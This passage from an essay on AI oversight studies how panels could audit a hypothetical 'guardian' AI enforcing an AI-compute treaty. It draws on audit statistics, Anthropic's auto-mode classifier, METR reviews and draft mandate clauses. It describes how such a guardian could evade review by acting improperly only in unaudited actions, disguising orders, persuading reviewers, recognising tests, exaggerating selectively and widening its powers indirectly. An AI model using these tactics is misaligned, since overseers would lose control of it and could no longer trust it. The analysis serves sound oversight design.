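| As good as the testers | 13.6% | 2,202 |
| As good as the testers after 50 requests | 5% | 5,990 |

A guardian that inspects 1,000 data centres a year provides enough actions for the second row, but not for the third. If ten of those inspections were improper and reviewers with a 13.6% detection rate examined all 1,000, they would have a 77% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.864¹⁰). Training the reviewers would help more than giving them more files.

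Sampling is unsuitable for orders to armies. At eight orders a month, the guardian would need three and a half years to issue 336, so the panel should examine every order. Sampling works well for discovering that something is wrong with the guardian's inspections, but it is a bad way to prevent a war because catching one improper action leaves the others in place.

With a 5% false alarm rate, 336 audits would produce about 17 mistaken accusations and three correct ones. Someone would have to investigate all 20, and governments might stop taking the findings seriously.

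An AI reviewer can check everything instead of sampling, but only if the log is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Only while collecting files for METR did staff notice that the company had overlooked another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

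Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident was not in the original 141,000 records, so a better reviewer could not have found it there. A guardian's auditors should therefore draw their sample from logs kept by the transmitters and machines that carry out its actions, since a log kept by the guardian might omit some of those actions.

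### A guardian that expects audits

The formula assumes that improper actions occur at random and that reviewers detect a fixed share of them. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a guardian that expects audits and tries to avoid detection.

If the guardian can predict which actions the auditors will choose, it can behave properly in those and improperly in the rest, and no number of audits will catch it. The auditors should therefore draw the sample after the actions have happened, using a random process that the guardian can't observe or influence, such as a public lottery.

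Random selection doesn't stop the guardian from choosing the kinds of improper action that reviewers find hardest to recognise. If this reduced the detection rate from 89% to 10%, the number of audits needed would rise from 336 to 2,995. Founders should therefore measure detection using improper orders that someone has worked hard to disguise.

A guardian that waits before acting improperly is even harder to catch. Suppose it takes 9,999 proper actions and then one improper action that has enormous consequences. If the auditors choose 336 of the 10,000 actions, they have about a 3% chance of selecting the improper one and recognising it. Even if they do, they might be too late to undo it.

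Expecting audits can also make a guardian behave better. Let *a* be the chance of an audit, *g* the guardian's gain from an improper action and *l* its loss if the auditors catch it, such as the suspension of a power it values. The action isn't worthwhile if

*adl* > (1 − *ad*)*g*.

If reviewers audit a third of the guardian's actions and detect 89% of the improper ones they audit, the penalty for being caught has to be at least 2.4 times the gain from acting improperly. If they detect only 13.6%, it has to be 21 times the gain. No penalty works if the improper action would put the guardian beyond anyone's control, because no one could then impose it.

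A guardian might also recognise that a crisis is simulated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Whether reviewers should read the guardian's reasons

The guardian's written record gives the panel facts the panel may not get elsewhere, but it also gives a very capable system a chance to argue for a bad order. Auto mode avoids this by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. Before settling on that design, Anthropic tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and tool outputs as well, and the classifier did worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision.

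A version with even less context, given only the agent's actions, missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The reviewer has to know what the user authorised, and a guardian's panel would similarly need the mandate and any request from a government.

Even the chosen design loses useful information. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In the border crisis, a panel that never saw the guardian's reasons might not learn about the secret missile base that made the order sensible.

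The panel could get most of the facts without the persuasion by working in stages:

1. One group sees the proposed order, the mandate and evidence from outside sources, and writes down a provisional decision.
2. A second group reads the guardian's reasons and extracts every factual claim that someone could check.
3. Investigators check those claims without using the guardian's systems.
4. The first group receives the confirmed facts, without the guardian's wording, and makes its final decision.

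This would take too long in some emergencies, and the guardian could still mislead the panel by choosing which true facts to report. But founders can test how much the guardian's reasons help by giving the same planted orders to two groups of reviewers and showing the reasons to only one. Suppose the reasons cut the detection rate from 70% to 50% but cut false alarms from 30% to 5%. Reviewers would then approve more bad orders and block far fewer good ones, and the founders would have to decide which mattered more for each power.

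The second group might also notice something that the order alone doesn't reveal. Anthropic treats checking an AI system's actions and reading its reasoning as complementary. A system that hides its aims may still propose a forbidden action, and one that proposes a harmless-looking action may reveal a bad aim in its reasoning. But visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the British government's tests of new models.

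### Reviewing a more capable mind

These methods rely on careful reviewers being able to recognise an improper order if they have the right facts. Rost doubts that reviewers could do this when the system is far more capable than its overseers, even if the system sincerely tries to follow its mandate.

Rost starts with institutions that already know more than their supervisors. Politicians know less about money than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bankers and replace them. These checks work separately, so a central bank that explains itself badly may still face questions and lose its leaders. Rost thinks they all depend on a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern, which he calls cognitive comparability. If overseers can't evaluate a guardian's performance, they also can't assess its explanations,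 ask useful questions or know when to punish it, so the checks would all fail together.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes, is an example of the first. Its developer kept the method secret, and publishing it would have solved that problem. Better tools for examining AI systems might likewise expose a guardian's reasoning, but they wouldn't help if its plan depended on thoughts too complex for any human to follow.

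Rost's argument here is partly true by definition. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks must fail beyond that point. Rost also answers a related objection, that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superintelligence, by showing that those standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing bodies. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish whether reviewers could evaluate a particular guardian. They might be able to judge it on some questions but not others.

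People might not need to match the guardian's abilities if they had AI reviewers that could. Auto mode's result is encouraging because an AI model recognised dangerous commands far more often than people did. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI reviewers, which might share the guardian's blind spots or cooperate with it. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. A panel shouldn't count a review by a copy of the guardian as an independent opinion.

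Planted orders help because the founders can know that an order is improper without being clever enough to detect the flaw themselves. They could instruct another capable AI system to design an order that secretly serves one country and to record how, then see whether the reviewers find the flaw. Apollo Research tested auto mode in roughly this way. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. This method can expose a weak reviewer, but it can't prove that a reviewer would catch a guardian cleverer than the system that designed the tests.

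People often trust experts they don't understand because the experts' past decisions worked out well. How much a guardian's track record shows, however, depends on how often reviewers notice improper orders. Suppose reviewers have examined 300 of the guardian's orders and found nothing wrong. If they would have noticed every improper order, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its orders are improper. If they would have noticed only 13.6% of improper orders, they can be equally confident only that the share is below about 7%.

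Rost adds two problems. A guardian changes the world it acts in, so nobody can see whether an invasion it claims to have prevented would have happened. It may also understand the measures of success well enough to shape them. Founders could reduce the first problem by having the guardian record its forecasts in advance, including for crises in which it does nothing. If it gave 100 disputes a 60% chance of war, stayed out of them, and only 20 ended in war, it was exaggerating. But a guardian could forecast honestly for years and exaggerate only when it mattered. The record also couldn't show how accurate its forecasts would be in a kind of crisis that hasn't happened before.

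**Narrow questions.** Reviewers don't always need to follow the guardian's thinking to check what it did. The questions in a purpose review vary greatly in this respect:

| Question | How reviewers could answer it | Effect of a much cleverer guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Did the brigades move back 50 kilometres? | Satellite images | Small, if the images come from outside |
| Did the record mention the danger to the border towns? | Reading it | Small |
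| Would another warning have worked? | Forecasts by independent experts | Large, because it may know things they don't |
| Do a year's orders add up to a plan to control the region? | Looking for patterns across all the orders | Very large, because it could hide the pattern |

Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. This is probably the best of the three replies for the powers it fits. As with any narrower aim, the guardian would leave many dangers unaddressed, and reviewers who ask narrow questions about each order could still miss a harmful plan spread over hundreds of orders.

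### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk

Outside evaluators already have to judge AI companies using evidence the companies select. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered too small and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

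The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues had a narrower basis, Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. They wrote it before METR staff received broader access and described it as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers don't want.) They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

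This verdict separates whether a conclusion is probably true from whether the evidence establishes it. A guardian's panel should answer both questions. It might decide that an order was probably proper but that the record didn't establish this.

The October reviewers were reassured mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, so they could partly set aside their doubts about the models' aims. That reason wouldn't apply to a guardian, which founders would choose for its ability to stop armies. Its reviewers would have to rely on evidence about its aims and safeguards, where METR found the case weakest.

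In November, METR had greater access when it examined a different question. Even so, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. In its accompanying review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

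Someone also has to check the reviewers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that most of AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

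A guardian's panel could release the full evidence from old cases once secrecy no longer mattered, and let other experts decide those cases without knowing how the panel had ruled. The founders would need to compare the rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. If the panel and the experts each approved 90% of orders at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% would therefore be weak evidence that either group could judge the guardian.

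## A worked mandate tested against hard cases

Founders can test the text of a mandate much as they test its reviewers, by applying it to cases whose right answers they already know. The example here is an invented guardian AI that enforces a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs. No such treaty exists, and governments are discussing much smaller steps. In September 2026, for instance, the United States proposed that it and China warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

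### The treaty behind the example

The treaty's main terms come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a chip made by Nvidia) must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP on them would take about two years.

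Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. Other thresholds are higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and a former American executive order used 10²⁶, though those rules impose duties on developers and don't ban anything.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains both fixed limits and a purpose test, but applies them to different powers. It caps inspections of suspected sites at 20 per country a year. It sets no cap on sabotage and military strikes against illegal AI projects, but requires them to be "necessary and proportionate" and forbids using them as a pretext for regime change. A council reviews each strike afterwards.

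Whether anyone could verify compliance is still uncertain. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, reports that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

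### The first draft

In both proposals, an international technical body can pause a worrying training run for as long as it thinks necessary. The invented guardian takes over this job, with six ceilings:

| Ceiling | First draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Place | The guardian may act only at facilities on the treaty's register |
| 2. Number | It may issue at most 10 suspension orders in any 30 days (illustrative), each for one facility |
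| 3. Length | An order lasts at most 30 days (illustrative), and an extension counts as a new order |
| 4. Force | Its only physical action is to cut power to AI chips, through controllers that the states have installed |
| 5. Information | It may receive sensor readings, the register and operators' declarations, but no private messages or training data |
| 6. Expiry | Its powers end after three years (illustrative) unless every founding state signs a renewal |

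The other three clauses are:

- Purpose test: "The guardian may issue an order only to stop a training run that the treaty prohibits, or to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. It must have evidence from two independent sources (illustrative) and no clearly milder measure that would work about as well. The harm from the order must be proportionate to the danger. The guardian may not use an order to help any state or company, or to protect or increase its own power."
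- Amendment rule: "Only the treaty's council may change a ceiling. Raising one requires the signature of every founding state, and the increase ends after 90 days (illustrative) unless they all sign again. The guardian may report facts to the council but may not propose an increase."
- Review rule: "A panel that neither the guardian nor its operator controls receives every order and the reasons for it. The panel gets sensor readings directly from the facilities. An order lapses if the panel doesn't approve it within 72 hours (illustrative)."

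Ceiling 4 is realistic because the treaty concentrates chips in known buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that four of the eight proposals they compared included kill switches. They regard cutting a whole facility's power as a reliable last resort. The proposals would also have states keep AI chips apart from other computers, so a power cut would be less likely to stop systems such as hospital records.

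Ceiling 5 gives the guardian less information than Scher and colleagues would give human inspectors, who could examine training data under supervision. Cryptography could provide some of the missing information. An article in Lawfare explains that an operator can run agreed code on private data and prove the result without revealing the data.

### What each layer decides

The six cases below are invented, and their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

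| Case | Ceilings | Purpose test, as the panel applies it | Result under the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear breach at a listed facility | Allow | Allow | Right: the run stops |
| A permitted order with a political motive | Allow | Allow | Wrong: the order stands |
| An emergency that needs an eleventh order | Block | Allow | Wrong: a banned run continues |
| A year in which the guardian uses every order | Allow | Allow each order | Unclear: nobody examines the total |
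| Small orders that close a national industry | Allow | Allow each order | Wrong: the industry stays closed |
| A request by the guardian for wider powers | Block | Doesn't apply | Partly wrong: the guardian can still gain some of the powers indirectly |

### A clear breach

The operator of a facility with 20,000 H100s declares that it is only answering users' questions, but the facility's power readings and network traffic look like training. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a training run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. The guardian therefore cuts the power for 14 days without waiting for the panel, which confirms the order the next day.

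The requirement for two sources matters even in this easy case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured how often they raise false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since measured the false-alarm rate for a single chip running small models. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

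That is an impressive result for one chip, but if 20,000 chips each raised false alarms at the same rate, the facility would have about 55,000 false alarms a day. A real system would combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm, and nobody yet knows how well that would work. Until someone does, the guardian should respond to an alarm by looking for other evidence, and shouldn't issue an order based on an alarm alone.

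### A political motive

Over a year, 12 facilities produce equally suspicious readings. Six are in the operator's home country or allied countries, and six are in rival countries. The guardian suspends one facility in the first group and five in the second. Each suspension order has good evidence behind it, so the panel approves all six orders.

The purpose test already forbids helping a state, so the review rule is the clause that failed. It sends the panel one order at a time and omits cases in which the guardian did nothing. The founders could add: "The panel also receives every case in which the evidence would have supported an order but the guardian didn't issue one. Twice a year (illustrative), it compares these cases with the orders, without knowing which countries are involved." The list of these cases should come from the facilities' sensors, because a biased guardian could leave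 out states it favors.

The comparison would give the panel grounds for suspicion, but not proof. Even if the guardian had chosen six of the 12 facilities at random, there would be a 4% chance that five or more were in rival countries.

The revision takes up the panel's time and creates a list of facilities with suspicious readings, which is dangerous because spies would want it. It could also lead the guardian to suspend an innocent facility in a friendly country to make its own record look balanced.

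### One order too many

Someone leaks a powerful new training method, and eleven facilities start banned runs in the same month. The guardian suspends ten of them. The program blocks the eleventh suspension order, although the panel would approve it.

The narrowing rule worked as intended here, but ceiling 2 failed. The harm may be small, because Scher and colleagues would require any state that discovers a banned run on its territory to halt it. The guardian can report the eleventh run to that state's government, and an honest government will stop it, but the case becomes serious if the government is behind the run.

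The founders could add an emergency reserve: "The guardian may issue up to five further orders in any 365 days (illustrative), each signed by both the United States and China."

The founders now have to plan for a faulty guardian that issues 15 orders in a month. Each power can also protect its own companies by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either power could use the reserve against the other, which seems worse.

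### A year at the limit

The founders expected about three orders a month, or 36 a year. The guardian instead issues the maximum of ten every 30 days, about 120 over the year, and the panel approves each one. The year might have been unusually dangerous, or the limit might have become a target.

The review rule fails again because only individual orders trigger a review, so the first draft doesn't require anyone to check whether most of the orders were necessary. A revised rule could read: "If the guardian issues more than 60 orders in any 365 days, the cap falls to five in any 30 days, unless the panel finds within a month that most of the orders were necessary." The numbers are illustrative. The panel would use the clustering tests and outside estimates described earlier.

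The lower cap would still allow more orders than the founders expected the guardian to need. But if the danger is real and the panel is slow, the guardian would lose half its allowance of orders during a crisis. The guardian could also stop at 59 orders every year to avoid the wider review that 60 would trigger.

### Closing an industry with small orders

A country has eight listed facilities, each with 10,000 H100s. One is late updating its register entry, another has a gap in its sensor readings, and the rest have similar faults. The guardian suspends each facility for 30 days, finds new faults, and suspends the facilities again. This takes eight orders every 30 days, so the program allows it, and the country's AI industry stays closed all year.

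Each order also has a respectable purpose. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires operators to power off chips whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use, and the invented purpose test copies this requirement. A panel looking at one sensor gap may reasonably find a month's pause proportionate.

Ceilings 2 and 3 fail here because they limit the number and length of orders but not their total effect on one country. A cumulative budget would fix this: "In any 365 days, the guardian may suspend at most 15% of a country's listed computing capacity, averaged over the period (illustrative)." The country has 80,000 chips, or 29.2 million chip-days a year, so the budget is 4.38 million chip-days. A 30-day order against one facility uses 300,000 chip-days. The guardian can therefore issue 14 full orders against the country in a year, while shutting down all its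 capacity for the year would take about 97.

The budget also protects a guilty country. If its government started banned runs at all eight facilities, suspending them would use 80,000 chip-days a day, and the budget would run out in less than 55 days. Other governments would have that long to find another way to stop the runs.

Exempting proven breaches from the budget would break the narrowing rule, because the panel would decide what counts as proven. The founders could instead allow extra chip-days when both powers sign for them, which would have the same drawback as in the emergency reserve.

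### A request for wider powers

After two years, the guardian reports that it can no longer do its job properly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP could now produce what took 10²⁴ when the treaty began. The guardian asks for a lower training limit, authority over smaller sites and the power to stop dangerous research.

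So far the mandate works. Even if the request's facts are all correct, the amendment rule still bars it, and the program would reject any change that the founding states hadn't signed.

However, the guardian could get the first two powers without any change to its ceilings. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the technical body can change the training limits and the definition of a chip cluster immediately when delay would be a security risk, and the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. MIRI, the research institute that produced the proposal, also says in its later *Summary* (2026) that the technical body would update thresholds to keep up with new developments. Suppose the body reads the guardian's report and cuts the cluster limit from 16 H100s to four, which together cost about $125,000. Many small companies and universities would then have to join the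 register, and ceiling 1 would let the guardian switch off their chips.

The amendment rule failed because it protected the permission limits but not the definitions they rely on. A revised rule could read: "The guardian's powers follow the treaty's definitions as they stood when this mandate began. A later change to those definitions extends the guardian's powers only if every founding state signs a separate amendment."

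Drafters can't avoid the problem by getting the definitions right the first time. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft defines a cluster by its computing speed alone. Scher and colleagues also count its memory, to make it harder to spread an illegal run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced further research on such runs.

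The revision leaves a gap in enforcement. When the technical body tightens a limit in an emergency, the guardian has to keep applying the old limit until the founding states sign the new one, and human inspectors have to enforce the new limit without the guardian's help. Operators would also have to follow two sets of definitions at once.

### Cases that no redrafting settles

Some failures would remain however carefully the founders revised the text, most obviously a breach at a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to break down as dangerous runs need less computing. They report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% of top speed, 5,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Even if the founders deleted ceiling 1, the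 guardian couldn't switch off chips that nobody had found. Letting it search for them would require giving it access to private buildings and communications worldwide.

A training run can also be legal but dangerous. Its size is only a proxy for what the finished system can do, and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues doubt that size will remain a good enough proxy. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. A lower size limit would catch some dangerous runs but also ban more runs that are harmless. A ban on "dangerous runs" would fit the treaty's purpose better, but no program could check it, and the guardian would know more than anyone else about which runs the ban covered.

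Deciding when the guardian's powers should end raises the same difficulty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Everyone can verify a date, but it may arrive while the danger continues. "When experts agree that AI is safe" is closer to what the founders want, but they could argue for decades over whether that condition had been met. Under ceiling 6, one founding state can end the guardian's powers by refusing to sign. If the powers continued by default, one state could keep them in force forever. Redrafting can change which side wins a deadlock, but the founders will still disagree about whether the danger has passed.

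The hardest case is a founding power that decides to break the treaty. Suppose it starts a banned run at one of its own facilities and disconnects the guardian's controllers. The guardian can report this but cannot stop it by force. If the founders gave the guardian enough force to defeat a great power, it would be far more dangerous, and the great powers would probably refuse to sign. Finke expects such powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but mentions a more favourable arrangement in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. One power could then halt the other's run by withholding its key, but it could also shut down the other's legal AI systems during an unrelated quarrel.
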